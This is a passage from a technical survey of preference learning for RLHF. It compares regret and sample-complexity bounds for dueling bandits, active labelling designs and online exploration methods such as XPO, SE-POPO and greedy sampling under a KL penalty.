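The new measure is about twice the excess loss for small errors, but far smaller than the excess loss for large errors on saturated pairs. For example, if the true gap is 10 and f predicts 0, the excess loss is 0.69 and the new measure is 0.0045. Such a pair hardly counts as a surprise, so the threshold needs no upper limit. For linear rewards, this dimension is of order d log(1 + 1/ε) if the reward range is constant.

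Their paper also criticizes the original version of the work by Bakhtiari and colleagues, which restricted the class of functions instead of the threshold. That approach needed a limit on the number of rounds in which the estimate was inaccurate for at least one option, but the proof counted only the rounds in which it was inaccurate for the option shown, which can be far fewer. Bakhtiari and colleagues have issued a correction that revises the definition, and SI-CDB's analysis uses the corrected version.

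### Regret bounds for linear rewards

With d features, and up to logarithms, GINOP's regret is of order d√T + κd³, and SI-CDB's is of order

d√(BT) + d²B²/σ′(2B)².

Both leading terms have the same dependence on d and T as Li, Zhao and Gu's lower bound of d√T. The bound for MaxInP and CoLSTIM is of order κd√T.

The two new bounds aren't directly comparable, because GINOP's regret averages the losses of the two options while SI-CDB's adds them, making it twice as large for the same choices. Ben Yahmed and colleagues also treat the reward range, B, as a constant. Tracking it through their proof gives a leading term proportional to B, compared with √B for SI-CDB and B^1.5 for RCDB-S. The lower bound doesn't contain B, so it doesn't show whether √B is the best possible.

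Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. This holds for the rate at which regret grows with d and T, but sufficiently precise ratings would still be more informative than comparisons.

### When the second term becomes small

Both papers describe the term with κ as lower-order because it grows at most logarithmically with T, but it can remain the larger term for a very large number of rounds. GINOP's leading term is d√T divided by the square root of the slope at the best pair. That slope is 1/4, so the leading term equals 2d√T, which exceeds the κ term, κd³, only when T is above κ²d⁴/4. The table gives this threshold for each algorithm with 10 features, ignoring logarithms and all other constants. For RCDB-S, it assumes that nobody flips any answers.

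| Algorithm | Leading term | Second term | Rounds until the leading term is larger, rewards in [−1, 1] | Same, rewards in [−5, 5] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCDB-S | B^1.5·d√T | d²B²(κ² + Bκ) | 1 million | 10²⁰ |
| GINOP | 2d√T | κd³ | 230,000 | 10¹² |
| SI-CDB | d√(BT) | d²B²κ² | 820,000 | 3 × 10²¹ |

For rewards between −5 and 5, the second term of GINOP's bound is about 22 million. No learner can lose more than 10 per round, so the bound is uninformative for about the first 2.2 million rounds.

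SI-CDB's bound is even larger because it contains κ². Zhang and colleagues set the threshold u to √σ′(2B), which is 0.0067 for B = 5, so that they can apply their result on the eluder dimension. Whenever either estimated gap is off by more than u, the proof bounds that round's regret by the maximum, 20, even though the actual regret may be tiny.

These figures compare upper bounds and don't predict the algorithms' actual regret. The proofs allow for early comparisons that are as saturated as possible, but a real learner may discard very poor options after a few answers. For logistic bandits with few detrimental options, Abeille and colleagues replaced the corresponding term with one that doesn't contain κ. Neither new paper proves a similar result for duels, so it is unclear how much of the second term is necessary.

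A bound that adds κ is much better than one that multiplies by it, even before the leading term dominates. GINOP's bound falls below κd√T after about 16,000 rounds for rewards in [−1, 1] and about 10,000 for rewards in [−5, 5]. After a million rounds with rewards in [−1, 1], GINOP's bound is about 30,000, compared with 95,000 for κd√T.

### Simulations of GINOP

Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested GINOP on three kinds of reward, with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, and averaged the regret over 20 trials.

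| Reward | Competing algorithms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with 10, 15 or 20 features | MaxInP, CoLSTIM, feel-good Thompson sampling | GINOP had the lowest regret |
| Ackley function, a standard test function with many local optima, learned with a kernel method | POP-BO, MaxMinLCB, MR-LPF | GINOP clearly beat the first two and was about level with MR-LPF |
| Cosine of a weighted sum of 10 features | NDB-UCB and NDB-TS, which use neural networks | GINOP had lower regret than both |

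Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute these results to how GINOP treats the slope. The kernel experiment offers some support for this, because MR-LPF was the only competitor whose leading term also does not contain κ, and the only one that performed about as well as GINOP.

The linear experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation. Its weights had length at most 2, so κ could be as high as 57, and the leading term of GINOP's bound would dominate only after about 8 million rounds. After 2,000 rounds, the bound is well above the largest possible regret, so the experiment can't test the bound.

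The settings also affected the results. CoLSTIM began with 300 random rounds in the 10-feature problem and 600 in the 20-feature problem, or 15% to 30% of the run. Ben Yahmed and colleagues followed the CoLSTIM paper's recommendations, but a shorter random phase might have narrowed the gap.

The simulations of GINOP can't have used the confidence radius from its theorem. In the problem with 10 features, the theorem's formula gives a radius β of about 36,000, while no allowed reward function can have a total loss above about 8,000 on 2,000 answers. The confidence set would therefore exclude no allowed reward function, and GINOP would keep showing very different options regardless of the answers. So the simulations show that the selection rule works well with a smaller radius, which the theorem doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues report no simulations of SI-CDB.

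### The cost of choosing each pair

With linear rewards or kernel methods, ω has a closed form, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues state that GINOP needs no more computation than existing algorithms. For general classes of functions, they leave an efficient implementation to future work. Finding ω for one pair then requires searching the confidence set for the two functions that disagree most about that pair. With 1,000 options, each round has 499,500 pairs of different options to check.

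SI-CDB needs fewer searches because it fixes the target first, which leaves only 1,000 possible comparators. But each round still requires refitting the model to all past answers and searching jointly over comparators and reward functions, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge can be demanding. They suggest starting each fit from the previous round's model and taking only a few gradient steps. The joint search can alternate between improving the comparator and improving the reward function, with a penalty that keeps the function inside the confidence set.

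The regret bound assumes exact fits and searches, so it doesn't apply to this approximate version. With a neural network, the search may miss the function that disagrees most with the current fit, and the learner would then underestimate its uncertainty. For language models, the options are all possible answers to a prompt, so listing the comparators is impossible, and algorithms build exploration into training or sampling instead.

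## Spending a fixed labelling budget on the most useful questions

Developers usually have far more prompts than they can pay people to judge. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) study a learner that can pick any prompt from a pool, and any two answers to it, with a budget of T labels. They evaluate only the final policy, by its suboptimality gap on the worst prompt in the pool, so showing people bad answers during labelling doesn't count against the learner as it would if they measured regret.

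### How random prompts can fail

Practitioners usually draw prompts at random. Das and colleagues construct a case where this fails, with N prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. The difference vector is (1, 0) for all but one of the prompts, and (−1/2, √3/2) for the last. The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the better answer scores α/2 higher than the worse one on every prompt.

A random sample of T prompts misses the unusual one with probability (1 − 1/N)^T. Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(N − 1), which makes the better answer win each comparison with probability σ(α/2) = 1 − 1/N. The probability that the sample misses the unusual prompt and the better answer wins every time is therefore

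(1 − 1/N)^(2T) ≥ 1 − 2T/N.

The likelihood then rises with the first weight and doesn't depend on the second, so the best fit of length at most α is (α, 0). This fit implies a gap of −α/2 on the unusual prompt, so the policy chooses the worse answer there and loses α/2, which equals log(N − 1). With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, the policy loses 9.2 in this way at least 90% of the time.

Two well-chosen labels would have been enough. If one label is for an ordinary prompt and the other is for the unusual one, and the better answer wins both times, the fitted weights equal the true ones.

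The argument only works if the budget is much smaller than the number of prompts, since otherwise the learner could label them all. More labels solve the problem here, unlike in the earlier example with four options, where the greedy policy kept failing however large the dataset became. The result also depends on judging the policy by its worst prompt, because the loss averaged over all 10,000 prompts is only 0.0009. The enormous reward gaps aren't essential. With moderate gaps, the ordinary prompts still leave the second weight undetermined, and a learner that sets it to zero makes the same mistake.

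### Asking about the least certain pair in the pool

Active Preference Optimization (APO) refits the weights after every label and computes the width √(zᵀH⁻¹z) for every pair of answers to every prompt, where H is the regularized information matrix with slopes taken at the current estimate. It then selects the widest pair in the whole pool for labelling. After T labels, APO averages its T estimates and chooses the answer to each prompt with the highest reward under that average. MaxInP uses a similar selection rule but first discards options that can't be the best, a step APO doesn't need.

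If features have length at most 1 and weights have length at most S, the suboptimality gap is at most of order

S^(3/2) · d√(κ/T),

up to logarithms. On any prompt, the loss can't exceed the error in the estimated gap between the best answer and the chosen one. This error is at most the average, over all rounds, of the confidence radius times the width of that pair. The pair was never wider than the one APO asked about, so the widths of the pairs it showed limit the loss. H is at least V/κ, which makes each width at most √κ times the width under V, and the elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of those to order √(dT). Dividing by T gives √(κd/T), and the radius contributes another √d.

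For 10 features and a target gap of 0.1, κd²/0.01 is about 95,000 labels if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and 220 million if they lie between −5 and 5. These figures leave out constants, logarithms and powers of S. An earlier method by Mehta and colleagues draws the second answer at random, and its bound is proportional to κ instead of √κ.

Das and colleagues believe that the factor √κ is unavoidable when losses are measured in reward rather than in winning probability. Liu and colleagues' lower bound for logistic bandits becomes d√(κ*/T) when converted to reward, which supports this belief if every available question is saturated. But each question in that problem compares an option with a fixed opponent, and a learner that can compare two good answers has better questions to ask. For a single prompt, GINOP's regret bound gives an average loss in reward of order d/√T plus κd³/T, so κ affects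 only the term that shrinks faster.

### When the largest difference is a poor question

APO's rule accounts for the slopes of past comparisons but not the slope of the next one, so it can keep choosing comparisons whose outcomes are almost certain. Suppose answers differ only in accuracy, whose true weight is 2. If two answers differ by z units of accuracy, their gap is 2z, and comparing them once adds z²σ′(2z) to the information about the weight.

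| Difference in accuracy | Reward gap | Better answer wins | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.0025 | about 40,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.105 | about 950 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 92% | 0.110 | about 910 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.022 | about 4,500 |

If the pool contains only pairs that differ by 1 or by 3, APO always picks pairs that differ by 3, because with one feature the width is proportional to z. It then needs nearly five times as many labels as it would with pairs that differ by 1. The larger difference would be better only for learning that accuracy is good, rather than how much it matters.

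The table also shows why a learner shouldn't simply look for near-ties. Shen and colleagues describe a common rule, entropy sampling, under which the learner picks pairs whose predicted winning probability is closest to 50%. Here the learner would pick the difference of 0.1, which carries the least information. If it instead picked the largest estimated gap, it would choose the difference of 3.

### D-optimal and G-optimal designs

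With several features, a good set of questions has to cover every direction as well. Optimal experimental design divides the labels among the available pairs to minimize some measure of the covariance H⁻¹. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of H, which minimizes the determinant of H⁻¹ and the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest value of zᵀH⁻¹z, the variance of the worst-estimated gap. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality because it doesn't require inverting H or specifying which gaps the model will have to predict.

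If all slopes are equal, a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that the two criteria lead to the same design. Let π(z) be the share of labels that go to pair z, and let V(π) be the sum of π(z)zzᵀ. For any design, the average of zᵀV(π)⁻¹z over the labels is the trace of the identity matrix, which is d, so the largest value is at least d. Moving a small share of the labels to a pair z changes log det V(π) at the rate zᵀV(π)⁻¹z − d. Under a D-optimal design, no such move increases log det V(π), so no pair has a value above d. After T labels, every squared width is therefore at most d/T.

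When the slopes differ, the same argument applies to √σ′·z and gives

σ′ · zᵀH⁻¹z ≤ d/T

for every pair under the D-optimal design. The variance of an estimated gap is then at most about 4d/T for a near-tie but can reach κd/T for a saturated pair. A G-optimal design treats all these variances alike, so it spends more labels on saturated pairs.

The D-optimal allocation suits a learner that only has to choose the best answer. To prefer an answer that is worse by g, the learner must misjudge the gap by at least g. If β is the confidence radius in the norm weighted by H, this is possible only when

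g√σ′(g) ≤ β√(d/T).

The left-hand side is small if g is close to zero or very large. Once T exceeds order κd², up to logarithms and powers of S, the inequality rules out large gaps, and any remaining mistake has a gap of at most order d/√T. A D-optimal design based on the true slopes would therefore remove √κ from the leading term for any number of prompts.

The slopes depend on the rewards the learner is trying to find, so the best design does too. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) calls a design locally optimal when it is best for particular parameter values. *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) treats a D-optimal design as a comparison graph with a weight on each pair. For three items with equal rewards, the best graph gives each pair a third of the labels. If the rewards are spaced 1 unit apart,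 the best-worst pair gets only 6%. Above a spacing of about 1.06, that pair gets none and the best graph is a path, the shape that did worst earlier for ten nearly equal items.

Ignoring the slopes amounts to assuming that people are indifferent between all options, as *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) points out. The alternative is to calculate the slopes from the current estimates and revise the design as answers arrive. One more label multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + σ′zᵀH⁻¹z, so a greedy version selects the pair with the largest σ′zᵀH⁻¹z. In the accuracy example, it would choose the difference of 1.2 once the estimated weight is close to 2.

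Labelling usually happens in batches, and finding the best batch exactly would mean searching an enormous number of subsets. Shen and colleagues start from the whole pool, calculate how fast the determinant would fall as each pair's weight is reduced, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast, but it scores pairs separately and may select several that are almost identical. In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues note that these designs rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that the quality of these approximations for deep networks is not yet well understood.

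### Fixing every question beforehand

Waiting for answers before choosing more questions slows down labelling. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) choose all the questions in advance. Their method, ODPO, computes an approximately G-optimal design without slopes, divides the T labels among the pairs accordingly, and fits the weights once. They assume that features and weights have length at most 1, so gaps can't exceed 2 and every slope is at least 0.105. Ignoring the slopes therefore makes the design worse by at most a constant factor.

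Once T is at least d², the suboptimality gap of ODPO is at most of order d/√T, up to a logarithmic factor. Scheid and colleagues also prove that for 16 or more features, every method has a gap of at least d/(4e⁵√T) on some problem. Apart from the logarithmic factor, the two bounds shrink at the same rate as T grows, but their constants are very different. With 16 features and a million labels, the upper bound on the expected gap is about 1.95, just below the largest possible loss of 2, while the lower bound is 0.000027.

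The guarantee requires access to the whole pool from the start. Scheid and colleagues consider prompts that arrive one at a time in an order chosen by an adversary. The answers to each prompt may differ only in one feature until the last prompt, where they differ only in a second feature. The learner then has only one label for the second feature, so no method can guarantee a small loss.

### How many labels a particular pool needs

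With bounded rewards, waiting for earlier answers before choosing later questions can't improve on the rate d/√T in the worst case, but it can save labels when a pool contains many easy pairs. Zhao and Jun study this for a pool in which every prompt has two responses. Their learner must order every pair correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few labels as possible.

Let λ(z) be the share of labels for pair z, and let H(λ) be the information per label under that division. After T labels, the error in an estimated gap is about √(zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z/T), times a logarithmic factor. The order is right if this error is smaller than the true gap |zᵀθ*|. The number of labels needed is therefore proportional to the largest value of zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z/(zᵀθ*)² over all pairs, and the best division of labels gives

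ρ* = min over λ of max over z of zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z/(zᵀθ*)².

The numerator is the G-optimal criterion with slopes. The denominator allows more error in pairs with larger gaps, because their order is easier to determine.

Since the true gaps are unknown, the algorithm works towards this design in stages:

1. It collects warm-up labels with a slope-free G-optimal design, to estimate the slopes to within a factor of 3.
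2. In each round, it computes a design aimed at the pairs whose order is still uncertain, collects labels and refits the weights.
3. It drops every pair whose estimated gap is above a threshold, halves the threshold and repeats the second step until no pairs remain.
4. It asks all the questions from these rounds again and fits the final model to the new answers.

The last step roughly doubles the number of comparisons in the main phase. It is needed because the confidence bound that Zhao and Jun use is valid only when earlier answers don't influence the choice of questions.

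Up to constants and logarithms, the total number of labels is at most ρ* + κd². By the inequality for D-optimal designs above, ρ* is at most d times the largest value of 1/(g²σ′(g)) among the gaps g in the pool. For 10 features and gaps between 0.1 and 5, this bound on ρ* is about 4,000. A fixed G-optimal design that ignores the slopes has a bound of order κd/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap, as Jun and colleagues note for the related problem of finding one best option. In the same example, κd/Δ² is about 150,000 because it combines the smallest gap with the smallest slope, even though they belong to different pairs.

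Zhao and Jun describe the leading term as near-optimal when gaps are bounded. They prove that every method with the same guarantee needs, on average, at least (8ρ*/κ) · log(1/(2.4δ)) labels, with κ taken over the true gaps in the pool. In the proof, they change the weights just enough to reverse the hardest pair and limit how much the answers could reveal about the change. κ enters because this limit uses the maximum slope of 1/4, while ρ* uses the actual slopes. The lower bound is ρ* · log(1/(2.4δ)) divided by κ/8, a factor that is below 1 if no gap exceeds 1 but about 19 for gaps of up to 5 and 2,750 for gaps of up to 10. The lower bound also does not establish whether the additional κd² labels are necessary.

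For saturated pairs, ρ* can greatly overstate how hard it is to establish the order. If the pool is a single pair with a gap of 10, ρ* is 220, but a direct calculation of the information needed to establish the order gives 1.4. ρ* is larger because it reflects the harder task of measuring the gap.

The objective also requires many comparisons of nearly tied pairs. Halving the smallest gap can quadruple ρ*, and an exact tie makes it infinite. Yet a mistake on these pairs harms the final policy least. A learner judged only on its policy could stop asking about a pair once the gap is clearly too small to matter.

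### A simpler greedy rule

Zhao and Jun also propose a rule that needs no design calculation. It asks about the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the confidence interval) − |estimated gap|.

The greedy rule picks the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most before it excluded zero. Suppose three pairs have estimated gaps of 2.0 ± 1.5, 0.2 ± 0.6 and 0.1 ± 0.2. APO would choose the first pair because it has the widest interval, although its order is already clear. Entropy sampling would choose the third, which is closest to a tie. The greedy rule would choose the second, because its margin of ±0.6 would have to shrink by 0.4 to exclude zero, compared with 0.1 for the third.

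Zhao and Jun prove a large saving in an example where each of d pairs tests a separate feature. One gap is ε and the rest are 1. APO divides its labels almost evenly and needs order d/ε² of them, while the greedy rule stops selecting the easy pairs and needs order d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 compared with 200, before constants and logarithms. They have no such guarantee for other pools, and the confidence intervals assume that earlier answers don't influence which questions are chosen, although here they do.

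In tests on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, with a linear reward on features from a small language model, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five other rules, including random choice, entropy sampling, APO and greedy D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly. Zhao and Jun attribute the slow improvement to the rule not using the labels, although their formula for it includes slopes at the current estimate, which depends on the labels.

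The multi-stage algorithm was tested on artificial pools of 100 pairs with 15 features. In each pool, sixty pairs had gaps between 0.61 and 1. The other forty had gaps below 0.1 and varied in only two of the 15 dimensions. A pair counted as settled when its estimated gap exceeded an approximate confidence width. The algorithm had settled more pairs than any of its five competitors after about 10,000 labels, and again after about 20,000. Entropy sampling did much worse than the rest because it concentrated on the forty close pairs and learned little about the other dimensions.

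No gap in this experiment exceeded 1, so every slope was at least 0.197. The results support accounting for gap size, but they don't test how the algorithm handles saturated pairs. The tested version also reused all its labels and needed only 75 for the warm-up. At 95% confidence, the theorem's formula would require about 6.5 million warm-up labels, or 65,000 for each pair in the pool.

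## Online training of language models: exploration bonuses or plain sampling

In online RLHF, the language model writes the answers that people compare, and developers update it as the labels arrive. Algorithms can't search all possible answers for the most uncertain pair, so they explore by changing how likely the model is to produce each answer. Some add a bonus to the training loss so that the model produces more unfamiliar answers. Others rely on ordinary random sampling, which has strong guarantees only when the KL penalty is strong.

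### The reward inside a policy

The usual objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near a reference model:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with y. The best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent answer once in 1,000 attempts, and that answer is 5 units better than all the others. The best policy gives it 13% of the time if β = 1 and 96% of the time if β = 0.5.

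Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward gaps between answers, and every policy therefore implies a set of gaps. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses these gaps to fit the policy to comparisons by maximum likelihood, without a separate reward model. Online DPO repeatedly draws two answers from the current policy, collects a label for which is better, and refits the policy.

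Xie, Foster and colleagues prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) that online DPO can fail even with only two possible answers. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which online DPO has a constant probability of losing at least 1/8 in each of the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds. That is 134,000 rounds for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005.

Plain sampling from the reference model can miss a good answer that the model almost never gives. Suppose β = 0.01, the good answer's reward is half a unit higher than the ordinary answer's, and the reference model gives the good answer once in 270,000 attempts. The best policy multiplies the good answer's odds by e^50, so it gives that answer almost every time. But two draws from the reference model are nearly always both the ordinary answer, and comparing them provides no information about which answer is better.

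### A bonus in one extra term

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) draws one answer from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference model. After each label it chooses the policy that minimizes

(DPO loss) + α Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ).

The extra term lowers the probability of answers that the reference model gave, which leaves more probability for others. It is also a form of optimism. Let V(x) = β log Z(x), which is the highest penalized value possible on prompt x if the policy's implied reward r is right. Then

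−β log π(ỹ|x) = V(x) − r(x, ỹ) − β log π_ref(ỹ|x).

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so minimizing log π(ỹ|x) favours rewards under which the best policy would be much better than the reference answer. If these rewards are too optimistic, the next labels correct them.

Subtracting r(x, ỹ) is essential because a bonus for V alone leaves the set of fitted policies unchanged, as Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt raises V without affecting the comparisons or the policy, so the learner can increase the bonus without exploring. For several other penalties, they find that such a bonus pulls the policy towards the reference model. XPO's term avoids the problem because adding a constant raises V(x) and r(x, ỹ) equally. It also meets their condition for optimism, which requires the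 bonus to favour answers more strongly when the reference model gives them less often.

The proof for XPO starts from an exact formula for the loss. Let π* be the best penalized policy, draw y from π and ỹ from the reference model, and let g_π and g be the implied and true reward gaps between y and ỹ. Then

J(π*) − J(π) = β E[log π(ỹ|x) − log π*(ỹ|x)] + E[g_π − g].

The bonus controls the first term. The second term is the error on the kind of pair that people label, but the existing labels came from earlier policies. The proof relates those labels to the current policy using the coverability C, the smallest number for which some single distribution gives every answer at least 1/C of the probability that any candidate policy gives it. With two possible answers, C is at most 2, no matter how rarely the reference model gives the good one.

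If rewards span a range of R_max, the best policy found in T rounds has a loss of at most order

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C log(NT/δ)/T),

up to a factor of log T. Here N is the number of candidate policies and V_max limits the size of β log(π/π_ref). The bound contains no factor of e^(1/β), so XPO remains efficient in problems where online DPO fails.

However, e^(2R_max) is about κ², and the number of labels needed for a given loss grows with the square of e^(2R_max). That square is about 3,000 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and 2 × 10¹⁷ if they lie between −5 and 5. Xie and colleagues describe exponential dependence on the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. They also note that the training loss is non-convex and probably becomes harder to minimize as β shrinks.

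### Improving the opponent in stages

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential factor to what each sampled answer is compared with. Suppose the best answer is 10 units better than a typical reference answer, and the current policy's answer is 8 units better. The best answer would beat the reference 99.995% of the time and the policy's answer would beat it 99.97% of the time, so comparisons with the reference barely distinguish the two. In a direct comparison, the best answer would beat the policy's answer 88% of the time.

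Their algorithm, SE-POPO, first controls a loss that comparisons can measure easily. Its preference-based regret is the sum over rounds of

P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′),

where y* comes from the best policy, y from the current one and y′ from a fixed policy called the sampler. The bonus is the current policy's average chance of beating the sampler under its own implied reward. After T rounds, the preference-based regret is at most of order

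√(dT log(T/d) log(N/δ)) + βDT,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and D is the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference model. No exponential factor appears because the bound doesn't convert winning probabilities into rewards.

That conversion is cheap when the sampler is good. If y is at most 1 unit better than y′, Chen and colleagues prove that

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R_max · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

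SE-POPO therefore runs about R_max stages and uses the policy from each stage as the sampler for the next. The first sampler is the reference model, which may be very poor. In that case the best answer beats it almost every time, so a policy with low preference-based regret must also beat it well over half the time. An answer that wins 73% of the time has a reward 1 unit higher than its opponent's, so each stage raises the reward by a roughly constant amount until the sampler is good enough for the inequality to apply. GINOP and SI-CDB also benefit from comparing good options, but they search for a suitable pair in every round.

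The number of labels needed for a loss of ε is of order

d · R_max⁷ · log(N/δ)/ε²,

up to logarithms. For rewards between −5 and 5, R_max⁷ is 10 million, compared with 2 × 10¹⁷ for the corresponding factor in XPO's bound. The two bounds differ in other ways, so this is only a comparison of how they grow with the reward range. SE-POPO's theorem also assumes that D is bounded and that β shrinks faster than 1/√T, so the penalty almost disappears.

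The theorem also defines d differently, as the number of features of a pair in which winning probabilities are assumed to be linear. A Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards makes the log-odds linear instead, and reproducing its S-shaped probabilities may take many more features. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other preference models with a general complexity measure, but the bound is useful only if that measure is small.

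Computing the gradient of the bonus requires fresh answers from the model at every step, which was too slow for the experiments. They instead used the average of σ(−β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x))), which can be computed from the sampler's answers alone. This changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence from the reference model. Like XPO's extra term, the simplified bonus lowers the probability of the opponent's answers.

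An experiment without bonuses supports their explanation of saturation. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO for three rounds, using a reward model as the judge. Drawing both answers from the current model led to a final win rate of 91.2% against the starting model, compared with 89.4% when one answer came from the starting model. The average rewards were much further apart, at −0.02 and −2.63. (The table for this experiment appears to swap these two rewards, since the paper's main results give −0.02 for the first method.)

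### A bonus that depends on past comparisons

The bonuses in XPO and SE-POPO don't directly measure which differences people have already judged. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add such a measure in an algorithm called DEPO. They average the hidden states of a frozen language model over each answer and compress the result to 512 features. From the difference vectors z of past pairs they build V, and the bonus becomes the average of

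σ(implied gap + c√(zᵀV⁻¹z)),

where c sets the amount of optimism. As in MaxInP, an answer gains more from its uncertainty if it differs from the opponent in ways that few comparisons have tested.

DEPO's preference-based regret is at most of order √T · log(N/δ) + e^(O(S)) · d√T, up to logarithms, where S is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector. The exponential factor returns because the confidence radius depends on the smallest possible slope. Assuming that the average of zzᵀ has a minimum eigenvalue of at least γ in every round, Zhang and colleagues replace d√T with √(dT/γ) plus a term that doesn't grow with T. But z has length at most 1, so the d eigenvalues sum to at most 1 and γ can't exceed 1/d. This makes √(dT/γ) at least d√T, so the replacement can't improve the rate, except perhaps in the logarithms.

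The practical version also loses much of the bonus's intended effect. It evaluates the bonus only on stored pairs, whose uncertainty the policy can't change, so the uncertainty affects training only through the slope of σ. Zhang and colleagues scale the uncertainty to about 0.02 for a typical pair, which by self-concordance changes the slope by at most 2%. If their code follows the published formula, the data-dependent part of the bonus has little influence on training.

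### When the KL penalty makes a bonus unnecessary

Greedy sampling draws answers from the policy that maximizes the current reward estimate minus the penalty, without an exploration bonus. Its guarantees assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. They are stated in terms of η = 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty.

The penalty then keeps each answer's probability within a factor of e^η of its probability under the reference model, because e^(ηr) and its average Z both lie between 1 and e^η. Wu and colleagues used this property to show that a greedy policy can work with fixed datasets, and they also apply it to online training. Their algorithm draws one answer from the fitted policy and one from the reference model, then refits the reward by maximum likelihood. For fixed η, its regret is of order d_E · log(NT/δ), where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d_E is a version of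 the eluder dimension.

This is consistent with the failure of online DPO. In the example with β = 0.01, η is 100, and the limit on the probability ratio is e^100. With η = 1, no policy could make the rare answer more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, so failing to find it would make very little difference.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove in September 2026 that the same algorithm doesn't need the eluder dimension. Its regret is at most of order

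ηe^(2η) · log T · log(NT/δ).

The proof has three steps:

1. The loss in round t is at most η times the average squared error of the reward estimate, under a policy between the fitted one and the best one. For duels, the relevant error is in the gap to a reference answer.
2. Summed over the policies used in earlier rounds, the average squared error of the current estimate is at most of order log(NT/δ). Any two policies in the proof differ by a factor of at most e^(2η) on every answer. The error in step 1 is therefore at most e^(2η) times the error under each earlier policy, and averaging over t − 1 of them gives order e^(2η)log(NT/δ)/(t − 1).
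3. Summing 1/(t − 1) over the rounds gives log T.

Every earlier policy already covers every later one, so the proof doesn't have to count the surprises that the eluder dimension limits.

The drawback is that the bound contains the factor e^(2η), which is 7.4 for η = 1 and 485 million for η = 10. With a million rounds, 1,000 candidate reward functions and 95% confidence, the bound for η = 1 is about 2,400 ignoring constants, or 0.0024 per round. For η = 10 it is about 1.6 trillion, far more than any learner could lose.

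Wang and colleagues also analyse an optimistic algorithm whose regret is at most of order ηd_E or √(d_E T), whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, the greedy bound is better than ηd_E only if the eluder dimension d_E is above about 100 for η = 1, or above 6.7 billion for η = 10. Training often uses a weaker penalty than η = 10. Of three values tested for DEPO, β = 0.03 worked best, which corresponds to η = 33 if rewards span just 1 unit, and e^(2η) is then about 10²⁹.

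Simulations show the same trade-off, but they don't show how large the difference in regret would be for language models. Wang and colleagues used three prompts, three answers and five candidate reward functions, with numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than the optimistic algorithm for small and moderate η, and higher regret once η was large enough. Wu and colleagues used Bradley-Terry comparisons, with η = 1 and six possible answers. In their simulations, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimistic versions with small bonuses, so a bonus of the right size may help a little even with a strong penalty.

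The result also depends on the kind of penalty. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) extend the log T rate for an optimistic algorithm to a family of penalties that includes forward KL, the divergence with the two policies swapped. They also prove a loss of order 1/T for a sampling rule that uses a measure of the policy's sensitivity to reward errors instead of explicit uncertainty estimates.

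Forward KL doesn't keep likelihood ratios within a fixed range. Suppose η = 2, one answer has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, and the reference model gives the good answer once in a million attempts. The best policy under forward KL gives it half the time, 500,000 times as often as the reference model. Under the ordinary KL penalty, the best policy gives it only about 7.4 times as often as the reference model. The argument for greedy sampling therefore doesn't apply to forward KL. The constant in the optimistic algorithm's bound also grows with the likelihood ratio under forward KL, whereas it is 1 for ordinary KL.

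### What each guarantee measures

The results bound different losses, so a regret of order log T is not necessarily better than one of order √T. The table leaves out logarithms, including log N.

| Method | Loss that the theorem limits | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | Penalized reward lost by the best policy found | (V_max + R_max)e^(2R_max)√(C/T) |
| One stage of SE-POPO | Total win rate lost against a fixed sampler | √(dT) + βDT |
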